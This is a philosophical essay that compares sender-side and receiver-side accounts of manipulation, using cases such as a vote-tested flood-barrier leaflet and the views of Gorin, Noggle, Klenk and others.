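# Where manipulation lies: in how a message was chosen or in how it works on the hearer

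## Two places to look for manipulation

Moral philosophers use "manipulation" to mean a way of influencing what another person believes, feels or does. They usually distinguish it from coercion, which works by force or threats, and from rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) opens with ten tactics that someone called Irving might try on Tonya after plain reasons have failed to move her. For instance, he can exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag, or let her know that he will sulk. Most people would call most of these tactics manipulation, but they seem to have little in common, and no definition is generally accepted.

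Part of the disagreement is over whether a message is manipulative because of how the sender came to choose it or because of what it does in the hearer's mind. The two views usually give the same answer, but they seem to give different ones when somebody picks a perfectly good argument only because it works.

### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions. The identification question asks which forms of influence are manipulative. The evaluation question asks when manipulation is wrong, and why. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an FBI interrogator, tricks her into revealing where it is. He has manipulated her, and most people will think he did right. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a gentler case, in which a doctor words the odds of a treatment so that a severely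 depressed patient makes the choice her own considered judgment supports. Gorin calls this manipulation but denies that it is even pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is no consideration against it for the good result to outweigh.

The answers still constrain each other. If manipulation is all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and manipulation is always wrong, then nobody may ever influence anybody except by rational persuasion. Few people would accept that. The dispute about where manipulation lies belongs to the identification question, even when the cause is good. "It was all true, and the town needed it" may be an excellent defence of a leaflet, but the leaflet may still have been manipulative.

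### The path of a message

A sender could say many different things. A person or procedure chooses one of them, and the sender sends it. When the hearer takes it in, she might follow an inference or become frightened. She then forms a new belief or does something she would not otherwise have done.

A message's selection history is the process by which it, rather than another candidate, came to be sent. A message is selected for effect when the sender or a procedure chose it because it changes what hearers believe or do, whatever its merits as a reason. On a sender-side account, whether a message is manipulative depends on how or why it was chosen. The choice need not be made by a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hypothetical software that tries out different content and notifications on a platform's users and keeps whatever increases purchases or votes for a candidate.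 The winning version has a selection history even though nobody may have intended that version in particular.

The second place to look is the receiver-side mechanism, the mental process by which the message changes the hearer's belief, feeling or choice. A receiver-side account makes manipulation depend on how that process works, so it needs a standard for whether a mind is working well or badly. The usual standard is the hearer's rational capacities. Gorin defines these as the capacities to assess and revise beliefs by the basic rules of logic, weigh options against one's own beliefs, values and preferences, adjust all of these to new information, and act on one's judgment of what one has most reason to do.

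Influence can bypass these capacities or subvert them. Bypassing changes a belief or an action without engaging them, as people imagine subliminal advertisements do, though such advertisements almost certainly don't work that way. Subverting engages the capacities but makes them work badly. In Gorin's example, officials use a compliant press to frighten the public before they introduce a security bill. The citizens still deliberate about the bill, but fear makes them give too much weight to safety.

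### Harm and truth

Both kinds of account judge a process, unlike two simpler ideas, which define manipulation as influence that leaves people worse off or as influence by falsehood.

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, object to the first that a person can arrive at the same bad end state by many routes, including coercion, so we cannot tell from the end state which route she took. Cases with a happy ending raise the opposite problem. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, an essay on well-meant meddling, discusses the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly sets out to make other people happy and convinces a widow that the husband who had abandoned her wanted a reconciliation before he died. The widow presumably feels better for it, but Amélie's behaviour is still manipulative.

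Showing that every statement in a message is true does not show that the message is free of manipulation. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, observes that a manipulator can use red herrings, which are irrelevant facts that may be true. Iago leads Othello astray largely by directing his attention. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* argues that not all deceptions are manipulative and not all manipulations are deceptive. Even accurate information raises the question of manipulation, since somebody decided which information to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the worry that nutrition labels steer shoppers towards choosing by health rather than taste.

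Jongepier and Klenk use the word "process" more narrowly than it is used here, where it covers both choosing a message and reading one. Their "process views" are about the mode of influence, for example whether it is hidden or bypasses reason. Another idea is that a manipulator is negligent about whether his influence reveals reasons, meaning whether it helps the hearer see considerations that really support the belief or act. They class this idea under "norm views", because such a sender breaks a norm of proper influence.

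### The flood-barrier leaflet

A town is about to vote on whether to build a flood barrier. The campaign in favour drafts 200 leaflets. Every statement in them is true and every argument is valid, so the arguments are sound. The campaign tests the drafts on groups of readers and sends out the one that changes the most votes. An engineer who knows nothing of this writes her own leaflet, giving what she thinks is the best reason for the barrier. By coincidence, it matches the campaign's leaflet word for word.

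Both senders want votes, but they differ in what would have made them send something else. The engineer would have rewritten her argument if she had discovered it was weaker than she thought, however well voters received it. The campaign would have printed another of the 200 drafts if that one had persuaded more readers, even if its argument was weaker. The campaign cared enough about quality to keep false statements and invalid arguments out of the pool, but merit itself played no part in its choice among the remaining drafts.

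Suppose a voter finds one of the two leaflets on her doormat, unsigned. Whichever one it is, the page looks the same, and if we hold her mood and background beliefs fixed, she reasons the same way to the same conclusion and casts the same vote. On a receiver-side account limited to this episode, either both leaflets are manipulative or neither is, whereas on a sender-side account the campaign's can be manipulative and the engineer's not.

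If the winning draft won because one phrase in it frightens people out of thinking clearly, then the engineer's identical leaflet frightens them just as much. Both would then be manipulative on the receiver-side account, although the engineer meant only to give her best reason.

Some differences lie outside the reading itself. The voter may assume that whoever wrote the leaflet thought this was the best reason for the barrier, which is true of the engineer but may well be false of the campaign. She does not know about the other 199 drafts, and she might mind if she learned how the campaign had chosen. Much of the disagreement between the two kinds of account is about whether these facts bear on how well she reasons or only on how the campaign has treated her. The soundness of the argument does not settle this, because a person can accept a sound argument and still reason badly from everything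 she knows, for instance by failing to consider what its source would have left out.

The campaign might reply that it had to send something, and that any leaflet would have had some effect. Defenders of "nudges", small and non-coercive changes in how a choice is presented, have similarly argued that a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a packed subway train who is bound to bump into people, and who uses this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. He can't excuse that bump by saying that some bumping was inevitable. This defeats the general excuse, but it doesn't show that the campaign did anything wrong, because the campaign gave its voter a sound argument, while the man did his rival an obvious injury.

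### Four combinations

Selection for effect and the quality of the hearer's reasoning can vary independently, which gives four kinds of case.

| | Hearer reasons badly | Hearer reasons well |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for effect | Jill fears a lay-off. Jack reminds her of it so that, in her anxiety, she will give in about whose family to visit for the holidays. Agreed: manipulation. | A teenager knows which arguments work on her father. To get a later curfew she uses the one about the last bus, which happens to be a good one. Disputed. |
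| Not selected for effect | A nurse reads out the figure printed on a form, that 10 percent of patients die. The patient refuses an operation he would have accepted on hearing that 90 percent survive. Disputed. | A pharmacist tells a customer that two medicines interact dangerously, because they do, and the customer asks for another. Agreed: no manipulation. |

Noggle's example of Jack and Jill is useful because Jack need not say anything false. Everyone can agree that he manipulates her, but for different reasons: he picked the remark for its effect on her, and it gave her job a weight in the decision that it should not have had. Most textbook cases have both features. Iago also chooses his words for their effect and spoils Othello's judgment, so we cannot use the play to decide which of the two makes him a manipulator. The pharmacist does neither, so her case does not help us decide.

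The teenager's case has the same structure as the campaign's leaflet, at least if the father and the voter both reason well. It will tend to count as manipulation on a sender-side account but will not on a receiver-side one.

The verdicts are reversed in the nurse's case. Some evidence suggests that patients respond differently to survival and death rates, and a patient who lets the wording decide has reasoned badly, whoever chose the wording. Yet it sounds odd to say that the nurse manipulated him. It sounds odder still to speak of manipulation where there is no message at all. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger resembling the ex-partner he used to drink with and feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The sight bypasses his rational decision-making, but the stranger has not manipulated him. This counts against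 any account on which bad reasoning by the person affected is enough for manipulation. The nurse's case is less clear, because she did tell the patient something and somebody chose the form's wording.

### Acting manipulatively and being manipulated

Some of the conflict in the disputed cases may arise because "manipulation" can refer either to what a sender did (acting manipulatively) or to what happened to a hearer (being manipulated). *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* distinguishes the two by whether the expression implies success: "Bob manipulated Jane" does, and "Bob behaved manipulatively towards Jane" does not. Noggle likewise defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. One of his examples is Satan tempting the fasting Christ to turn stones into bread, which is manipulative even though Christ does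 not give in.

With this distinction, both sides could be right about the leaflet. Perhaps the campaign acted manipulatively but the voter was not manipulated. The patient's case would then be roughly the reverse, because his choice went wrong much as a manipulated person's does, although the nurse did nothing manipulative. It is harder to say whether to call him manipulated, since the word seems to imply that someone manipulated him.

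Not everyone would accept this settlement. Gorin imagines a presidential candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming. She adopts popular positions on other matters to win the election, argues well for them, and once in office pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular positions are also correct, so her voters have good reasons and act on them. He first judges that Green acted manipulatively. From this case and a similar one, he then concludes that a person can do what she has good reason to do, in light of those reasons, "and yet be manipulated into doing it". This further claim is about the voters, not only Green, and it needs its own argument. Someone could accept the verdict on Green and still hold that her voters, like the reader of the leaflet, were not manipulated.

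## Accounts that look at the hearer's mind

Gorin takes one receiver-side view, which he calls the Bypass or Subvert View, to be dominant among philosophers. It holds that whenever one person manipulates another, the influence bypasses or subverts the other's rational capacities. Gorin suggests that the view appeals to people because it fits many familiar cases, and because those who think manipulation is wrong and rational persuasion is fine tend to conclude that no influence can be both manipulation and rational persuasion. A manipulator must then be doing something to his victim's reason besides engaging it.

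On this view, all manipulation involves bypassing the victim's rational capacities, but not all bypassing need be manipulation. Daniel's craving at the sight of a stranger is therefore not a counterexample. To refute the view, Gorin needs a manipulator who leaves his victim's rational capacities working properly. He considers four readings of the view, from very strict to very generous, and offers a counterexample to each.

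### From bypassing to interference

On the strictest reading, manipulation completely bypasses the hearer's reasoning. The clearest examples come from writing on free will. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Black, who can control events in another man's brain and so determine what that man chooses. Alfred Mele imagined Beth, an academic whose dean hires psychologists to brainwash her into working harder. She becomes highly productive, but no reason for working harder plays any part in the change.

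Most manipulators have no such equipment and rely on their victims' ability to reason. In Gorin's case Election, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture at his rallies because he needs the votes of religious conservatives. His plan works only if they infer that he is like them and count this as a reason to vote for him. If the quotations win him votes, he has plausibly manipulated those voters, and he has done it through their reasoning.

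A defender can turn to the other half of the view and say that the candidate subverted the voters' reasoning, since they would probably have voted differently if they had known more about him. Gorin first considers defining subversion as active interference, in which the manipulator produces a psychological state that stops the victim's rational capacities from working properly. In Theater, an example he borrows from the philosopher Eric Cave, a man has grudgingly agreed to go to a play. Halfway there he sets off his companion's compulsion to check the stove, she turns back, and they miss the play. She had decided on reflection to go, and the compulsion keeps her from acting on that decision. In Legislation, where officials frighten the public before introducing a security bill, the fear interferes earlier, while citizens are still weighing the bill. It is less clear that active interference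 covers Election, where the candidate gives voters a false impression of himself but otherwise leaves them to think.

Gorin's counterexample is a case called Futile Treatment. Dr. Rasmussin's patient, Ms. Jackson, is ninety and in his judgment has no more than six months to live. She demands an expensive and scarce treatment for a condition that does not threaten her life. He has already decided not to provide it but doesn't want to hurt her by explaining why. Ninety percent of patients survive the treatment. He tells her, truthfully, that ten percent do not, and she decides that it is too risky. Rasmussin has only used a weakness she already had, her sensitivity to wording, and has not put her into a state that stops her from deliberating.

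### When reason fails at its job

Gorin's third reading, which he calls narrow purpose subversion, defines subversion by what the rational capacities are for, so it no longer matters who caused the weakness. The influence works by a process that prevents these capacities from serving the person's own ends, given her beliefs, values and preferences. Ms. Jackson thinks that nothing that might improve her health or lengthen her life is futile. By that standard she had good reason to insist on the treatment, and the doctor's wording led her to give it up.

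The narrow reading takes a person's ends and beliefs as given. Gorin objects with a case called Lucrative Suicide. Jacques believes in God, but he also believes that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, looks for the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over calmly, accepts them and kills himself. He reasoned properly given what he believed, yet James seems to have manipulated him.

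A defender can reply that Jacques was wrong about what would follow if God did not exist. Gorin's fourth reading, wide purpose interference, therefore gives the rational capacities a more ambitious function, that of guiding people towards whatever the actual reasons support, including reasons they do not recognize. Claudia Mills similarly proposes that a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin points out that James did not have to do this, because Jacques already took God's non-existence as a reason to die. Mills's proposal therefore has to include exploiting a mistake that the victim has already made.

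Lucrative Suicide is weaker evidence against the narrow reading than it first appears. Suppose Jacques had heard the same arguments from a visiting lecturer who knew nothing about him. He would have reflected in the same way and done the same thing, but hardly anyone would say that the lecturer manipulated him. Our verdict on James seems to depend on the inheritance, which is a fact about James. Someone who judges manipulation by the hearer's mind alone could say that James did something dreadful to Jacques without manipulating him.

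Futile Treatment is also a difficult case for the wide reading. Suppose the doctor is right that the treatment would be wasted on Ms. Jackson, and that the needs of other patients are among the reasons there are. Then his trick has guided her towards the choice those reasons support. We can still say that her rational capacities failed, because the wording guided her rather than those capacities, but then we are judging how she arrived at the choice and not just whether it was right.

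Gorin's last objection is that a manipulator who cares only about what works will sometimes use good reasons. If sound, this objection would defeat even the wide reading. But it rests on the disputed claim that voters like Green's were manipulated, and a defender of the view can deny that claim.

### Too strict or too loose

Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers whether "bypassing reason" could be a full definition of manipulation. This is a stricter test than Gorin's, because a definition must also exclude innocent influence.

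If bypassing means what hypnosis and subliminal advertising are popularly imagined to do, none of Irving's ten tactics for changing Tonya's mind is manipulation. Nagging and peer pressure both give her something to think about, even if it is only the prospect of more nagging. If bypassing covers every non-rational influence, the definition is far too broad, because it includes influence that doesn't seem manipulative. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs may move a smoker who learns nothing new from it. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end. Someone who dresses up for an interview wants to make an impression, although one day's clothes are poor evidence of what he is like the rest of the year.

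One response is to use "manipulation" neutrally, so that the interview suit counts as harmless manipulation. But then we have to explain what separates harmless manipulation from wrongful manipulation, which is much the same problem. Another response is to count emotion as part of reason, so that the picture is no longer a non-rational influence just because it frightens the smoker. This is reasonable, but we still need to explain which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which the idea of bypassing was supposed to do.

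In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) offer a more precise test based on whether the influence is hidden. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Futile Treatment fits this definition well, since Ms. Jackson does not know that the wording decided the matter. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level to steer its customers also fits. Nutrition labels do not, because they work openly and help shoppers to reflect. A graphic health warning presumably does not fit either, for the same reason.

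This account has difficulty with open pressure. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes a father who thinks his daughter Janice should save her money and not go to Brazil. He tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Barnhill remarks that Janice may see perfectly well what he is doing at the time.

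Faced with such cases, Susser and colleagues suspect that people who tempt or guilt others openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. They say such people act manipulatively but, strictly speaking, manipulate someone only if she remains unaware. This view rests on the psychological claim that once a person knows about an influence, she can take account of it in deciding what to do. That seems right for a salesman's flattery, which loses much of its force when the customer notices it. But guilt often persists after a person recognizes it. Janice can identify its source, think it unreasonable and still be unable to enjoy the prospect of the trip. If she cancels for that reason, knowing about the influence has not stopped it from working.

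Other philosophers have suggested that the manipulator need only hide his intention. This is more plausible for Janice's father, who talks about danger when he is worried about money. It does not fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, since everybody in the house knows what he wants. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator be able to deny his intention plausibly, but it is hard to see why the teenager would need even that.

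### Making the hearer reason worse

A better reply to the dilemma is to ask whether the influence makes the hearer reason worse, rather than whether it bypasses reason. The Stanford entry quotes Jason Hanna, who describes manipulation, or at least some kinds of it, as the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse".

On this view, the smoker's picture need not be manipulative. He may have known the death rates for years without their making any impression on him, and a photograph that frightens him can bring his fear closer to the size of the danger. Noggle's 1996 paper has a similar example, which Barnhill quotes at length. Someone describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and distinguishes it from manipulation because the speaker is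 trying to improve the listener's response, even though he does so by making her sad.

Two of Barnhill's cases show that the psychological mechanism alone does not determine whether an influence is manipulative. A homeowner bakes cookies before an open house so that the smell will make buyers more inclined to make an offer. A baker puts fresh cookies in an open window so that the smell will bring people in. The smell presumably works on the brain in much the same way in both cases, but only the homeowner strikes Barnhill as manipulative. The smell of cookies is a decent reason to buy cookies but a poor reason to buy a house, so judging manipulation also requires asking whether the response suits the purchase.

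Nagging and peer pressure also fit this approach better than they fitted bypassing. A boy who starts smoking because his friends jeer at him has deliberated, but he may have given their jeers far more weight than they deserve. The interview suit is a harder case. Perhaps it gives the interviewer a modest reason to favour the applicant, since it shows that he takes the interview seriously. But if she concludes from it that he will be diligent every day, it has made her reasoning a little worse, and he may well have hoped it would. Defenders of the approach can reply that interviewers expect the suit and discount it, which I expect is true of most interviewers but probably not all.

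Joseph Raz's account of manipulation raises the same choice between "non-rational" and "worse". In a sentence that the Stanford entry quotes, Raz says that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This describes Legislation well, since the citizens can still oppose the bill. But the account depends on what "perverts" means. If any non-rational influence perverts a decision, then the smoker's picture does too. If perverting a decision means making it worse, we need a standard for judging decisions.

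Massimo Renzo offers part of an account that looks at the hearer's mind. As the Stanford entry presents it, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons for action, in order to make her fall short. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Renzo holds that the manipulator uses her agency rather than bypassing it, because his plan depends on her deliberating and deciding, and he turns her deliberation to his own ends.

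The clause about wrong reasons matters in cases where everything turns out well. Barnhill describes a stubborn patient who will not take his heart medicine until a nurse asks flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. He has excellent reason to take it and does, so a standard based only on his choice would not count this as a failure. On Renzo's account he has still fallen short, because he took it to please her. If she meant to move him in this way, she manipulated him. The clause also covers Ms. Jackson, who gave up the treatment because of a turn of phrase, even if she was right to give it up.

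Renzo's standard still leaves open which reasons count. Jacques responded well to the reasons he thought he had, but perhaps badly to the reasons he actually had. Ms. Jackson may have had prudential reasons to take the treatment but moral reasons to leave it to someone younger. The Stanford entry holds that these accounts are difficult to evaluate until their defenders specify the relevant notion of reason. A theorist who decides what good reasoning would have led someone to choose can also easily mistake a difference in taste or circumstances for damage to that person's mind. Sarah Skwire, fairly or not, accuses the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller of finding manipulation in sales practices largely because poorer customers made choices that the economists would not have made.

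### Whose standard of good reasoning?

In 1996 Noggle avoided this dispute by taking the standard from the sender. His definition of manipulative action does not specify whose ideals the victim is meant to fall short of. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes the three candidates that Noggle considered. Noggle doubted that there is an objective standard for emotions, because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. He rejected the hearer's own ideals because a sender who did not know them could never tell whether he was manipulating her. He therefore chose the sender's ideals, much as we judge a lie by what the liar believed.

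This account handles a sincere alarmist well. Someone who spreads panic about a danger he thinks is enormous is not acting manipulatively, however wrong he is, because he is trying to make his listeners feel the fear he thinks they ought to feel. Noggle also accepted the less comfortable results that a racist who stirs up racial fears he believes appropriate does not act manipulatively, and neither does a sulking child who believes he is entitled to more attention.

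Werner adds two more cases. In the first, a racist school principal talks down to a student from an oppressed group to make her afraid and keep her from thinking clearly. He sincerely believes that fear and unthinking obedience are right for her, so on the 1996 account he is not acting manipulatively, although deliberately stopping someone from thinking is a very clear case of manipulation. The second case is more extreme. Egon believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests, and he will lie, threaten or flatter to get them there. By his own standards he can never lead anyone astray, so on this account he can never manipulate anyone. The principal's case is harder to dismiss than Egon's, because bigotry is common, whereas Egon might be considered a clinical case.

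Gorin makes a different objection, that Noggle's account leaves out paternalistic manipulators, who aim at behaviour they believe is well supported by reasons. I think Noggle can answer this, because his ideals apply to beliefs, desires and emotions as well as to actions. The nurse can believe both that her patient should take his medicine and that flirtation is a silly reason for taking it. If so, the account covers her, because she is trying to produce a desire that she herself regards as faulty.

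Barnhill accepts most of the 1996 account but thinks it includes too much. In one of her hypothetical cases, an adviser tells a president that decisions which look tough will get him re-elected, and the president invades a country for that reason. The adviser has stoked a self-interest that he considers excessive. Barnhill thinks he has given terrible advice but has not manipulated the president. She therefore adds that manipulation must make people fall short in ways that typically do not serve their interests, or are unlikely to serve them in the circumstances.

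Hanna adopts the objective standard that Noggle rejected. He can therefore say that the principal manipulates his student, whatever the principal believes, because she thinks worse as a result. But he also has to defend judgments about which emotions and reasons really are faulty. That seems acceptable in extreme cases, since we don't need a complete theory of appropriate fear to see that a student is better off when she can think.

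### Mistakes and pressure

Noggle has since changed his account, and in his 2025 book *Manipulation* he argues that all ordinary manipulation induces mistakes. According to the Stanford entry, this is meant to unite trickery and pressure. A trick works by giving the victim a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt. Pressure works when and because the victim chooses akratically, meaning against her own better judgment. The faulty mental state and the akratic choice are both mistakes, so nagging and peer pressure can count as manipulation even when nobody has been deceived.

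Much therefore depends on whether people who give in to pressure always act against their better judgment. If the teenager's mother still thinks he is too young for the phone, but buys it because he has worn her down, she has made the kind of mistake that the Mistake Account requires. If she instead decides that buying it is worth it for a month's peace, she has made no obvious mistake, even though he nagged just as much. Noggle could say that in this second case the teenager did not manipulate her, but made refusing so unpleasant that she bought the phone to end the nagging. Many people, however, would call the nagging manipulative in both cases, whatever the mother's reasoning. The Stanford entry leaves the claim about akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, unsettled and refers to doubts raised by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen.

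Accounts that define manipulation as influence through a mistake also need a further condition to distinguish a swindler from someone who is honestly wrong. A stranger who misreads a timetable and directs a traveller to the wrong platform gives her a false belief, and she acts on it. He has influenced her through a mistake, but he has not manipulated her.

### What these accounts take from the sender

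Most of these accounts do bring in something else, and they find it on the sender's side.

| Account | What happens in the hearer's mind | What the sender must do |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass or Subvert View | Her rational capacities play no part or work badly | Gorin says "intentionally" when he introduces the view but leaves it out of his formal definition |
| Susser and colleagues | She is unaware of an influence that exploits a weakness | Intend the influence and target the weakness |
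| Hanna | Her deliberation gets worse | Use non-rational means intentionally |
| Renzo | Something interferes with her efforts to respond to her reasons | Intend the interference, so that she will fall short |
| Noggle in 1996 | Nothing need happen | Try to produce a state that he himself regards as faulty |

When the nurse read out the death rate from a form, her patient's mind may have gone through exactly what Ms. Jackson's did. Any account that looked only at the hearer would have to treat the nurse and Dr. Rasmussin alike. Susser and colleagues, Hanna and Renzo can all say that the nurse did not manipulate her patient, because she did not mean to exploit anything or to make anybody reason badly. Intention separates manipulation from accident in their accounts, but it does not distinguish Rasmussin from a health department that prints a frightening and accurate picture on a cigarette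 packet, since both deliberately use something besides argument. Distinguishing them requires the condition on the hearer, specifically whether she ends up reasoning worse.

In Noggle's 1996 account, whether a message is manipulative depends almost entirely on the sender's beliefs. The hearer's beliefs and emotions matter only as what the sender is trying to affect, so this is a sender-side account even though it is framed in terms of faulty mental states. Barnhill gives the hearer's mind a larger role by requiring that the hearer actually fall short of an ideal, though the ideal is still the sender's.

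The intentions in these accounts are also narrower than an intention to persuade. The flood-barrier campaign wanted votes, but it would have been happy for voters to reason perfectly. Renzo's account and Noggle's 1996 account both require a sender who wanted the voter to go wrong, so on those accounts the campaign did not manipulate her. On Hanna's account it did not manipulate her either, if its leaflet did not worsen her deliberation. This holds even though the campaign never asked which of its 200 arguments was the best.

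## Accounts that look at why the sender chose the message

Some philosophers think that a sender who never asks which argument is best is already close to being a manipulator. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers" (quoted in Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*). The manipulator cares whether a reason will move the hearer, not whether it supports the conclusion, and Mills pointed out that a bad reason may move the hearer as well as a good one or better.

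Gorin replies that a good reason may work as well as a bad one. A manipulator who cares only about what works should use good reasons whenever they work best, and he then has no bad reason to disguise. Mills had also said that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones, and Gorin thinks she ran this together with a separate claim, that manipulators care only about what works. He drops the first claim and keeps the second, which he extends to people who offer no reasons at all, such as someone who smokes in front of a recovering nicotine addict and leaves cigarettes where the addict will find them.

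### Influence that does not track reasons

On Gorin's own account, manipulation is a process of influence that fails to track reasons. He contrasts it with honest persuasion, using the case of a speaker who realizes halfway through an argument that it is unsound, when her listener has noticed nothing and is about to agree. A manipulator would carry on, but an honest persuader would usually stop, because she wants him to agree for the right reasons.

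In a case called Trust Me, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he gives her sensible advice and sound arguments so that she will trust him. He would stop if he found out that she was gullible enough to believe the lie anyway. She is right to take the advice, but she is lucky, because he would have given her something worse if that had won her trust more reliably. Gorin calls this "normative luck".

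He distinguishes three kinds of manipulator. The first wants his victim to do something he does not think she has good reason to do. The second believes she has good reasons, but they don't motivate him, or they matter to him only as a means, as in Trust Me. The third, the paternalist, cares about her reasons. For example, a doctor might word the odds so that his patient will accept a useful operation. His aim depends on her reasons, since he would stop if he learned that the operation was useless, but he chooses his words only for their effect.

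Under this classification, if the flood-barrier campaigners work for the company that would build the barrier and don't care whether the town needs it, they belong with the man in Trust Me. If they want the barrier because the town needs it, they still aren't paternalistic manipulators, because Gorin's definition requires means that have no normative relation to the reasons for the act, and a sound argument for the barrier has one. Surprisingly, the public-spirited campaigners therefore fit none of the three descriptions, even though they tested their 200 drafts just as the company would have done. Why they wanted the votes seems to matter much more here than how they picked the leaflet.

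### Offering only reasons one accepts

The political scientist Keith Dowding starts from persuasion. He holds that a persuader must offer reasons she accepts for the belief in question, want to reach the truth together with her listener, and be willing to change her own mind. The unbelieving candidate who quotes Scripture at his rallies fails the first condition, because he does not regard the quotations as a reason to vote for anyone.

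The condition also helps with the case of James, who argued his cousin Jacques out of believing in God to inherit Jacques's money. James may well accept the arguments against God's existence. But he uses them to get Jacques to kill himself, and he does not think they are a reason for Jacques to do so. A visiting lecturer who presented the same arguments would be using them only for the conclusion he thinks they support.

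Gregory Whitfield objects that Dowding's condition excludes some open arguments in which the speaker reasons from premises that only the listener accepts. For example, an atheist might tell a Christian neighbour that her church's teaching on poverty supports a new tax, without pretending to share her faith. A weaker version of the condition requires only that the speaker think the reason supports the conclusion, even if other considerations outweigh it for the speaker. This version allows a teetotaller to recommend a local brewery's beer over a multinational's. The atheist is still a difficult case because he does not think church teaching is evidence about taxes at all. But perhaps he is claiming only that her faith commits her to supporting the tax, which he can sincerely believe.

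Neither version addresses the choice between one acceptable reason and another. If the campaigners agree with all 200 of their leaflets, they offer voters a reason they themselves accept whichever draft they print, and the test on groups of readers makes no difference. The requirement to be honest might still count against them if they concealed something voters needed to know. But anyone who thinks the selection itself was manipulative needs a different account.

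### Indifference to revealing reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues against Noggle's 1996 view that manipulators are trying to make people fall short of some ideal. A cafeteria manager who puts healthy food in the best position wants the children to eat it. If they choose it for no good reason, that is a side effect, and the manager would presumably be just as happy if they had thought about their health. Klenk concludes that we should define manipulators by their failure to care whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person.

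He compares manipulators with persuaders and coercers. A persuader wants the other person to change her mind because she understands the reasons for doing so. A coercer also depends on reasons, since a threat works only if it gives the victim a good reason to comply, but he does not care about her understanding for its own sake. A manipulator can do without reasons. He will show someone a good reason if that is the most effective way to get what he wants, but he would as readily use something else.

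To reveal a reason to someone, in Klenk's sense, is to make it more likely that she will do what reasons support, and do it because she recognizes those reasons. An emotional appeal can do this, so a photograph of a diseased lung can reveal a reason to stop smoking. The nurse who flirts with her patient does not reveal a reason to him, because he takes his medicine to please her.

This account handles Werner's objections, the racist principal and Egon, better than Noggle's does. Both men are sincere about their ideals, but neither is trying to show anybody a reason, so both act manipulatively. The sincere alarmist still does not act manipulatively, provided that he is trying to get people to see a danger he believes in. Nagging and sulking also count as manipulation, and we don't need to work out what mistake the victim makes when she gives in.

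It also allows for manipulation without a plan, and Klenk cites Kate Manne and Marcia Baron on this possibility. Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice, a fault in how a person habitually deals with others. Someone with this vice may sulk or turn on the charm because she is intent on getting her way, without thinking of herself as manipulating anyone. A person's habits do not settle whether a single act is manipulative, however, since campaigners who are usually scrupulous might on one occasion choose a leaflet by how many votes it would win. For single acts, Klenk proposes a test based on what the sender would have done.

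### What the sender would have done

The test has two conditions, which Klenk calls Negligence I and Negligence II. An influencer who fails either one acts manipulatively.

- **Switching condition** (Negligence I): if the method had not revealed to the hearer any reasons for doing what the influencer wanted, the influencer would have used another method.
- **Revealing condition** (Negligence II): if the influencer had chosen a given method, it would have revealed reasons to the hearer.

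For the leaflets, the conditions give these results:

| Sender | Meets the switching condition? | Meets the revealing condition? | Acts manipulatively? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Yes | Yes | No |
| The campaign, with ordinary voters | No | Yes | Yes |
| The campaign, with voters whom only reasons can move | Yes | Yes | No |
| An honest engineer who has made a mistake without noticing | No | No | Yes |

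In an ordinary town, only the switching condition separates the engineer from the campaign, since their leaflets are identical. The engineer would have rewritten hers if she had found that it gave voters no real reason. The campaign would not have printed an unsound leaflet either, but even a sound leaflet can fail to reveal reasons, for example if voters skip the argument and respond to a photograph of a flooded school. The campaign would have printed the winning draft even if it had worked in that way.

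Suppose that the town's voters respond only to reasons. A leaflet that revealed no reasons would have changed no votes, so the campaign would have dropped it and printed another. The campaign therefore meets the switching condition, although its procedure and motives have not changed. Whether it acts manipulatively now depends on what its voters are like. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, makes much the same objection to Susser and colleagues. He says that if manipulation has to stay hidden, then whether it occurs depends on how the victim responds, when it should depend on what the manipulator does.

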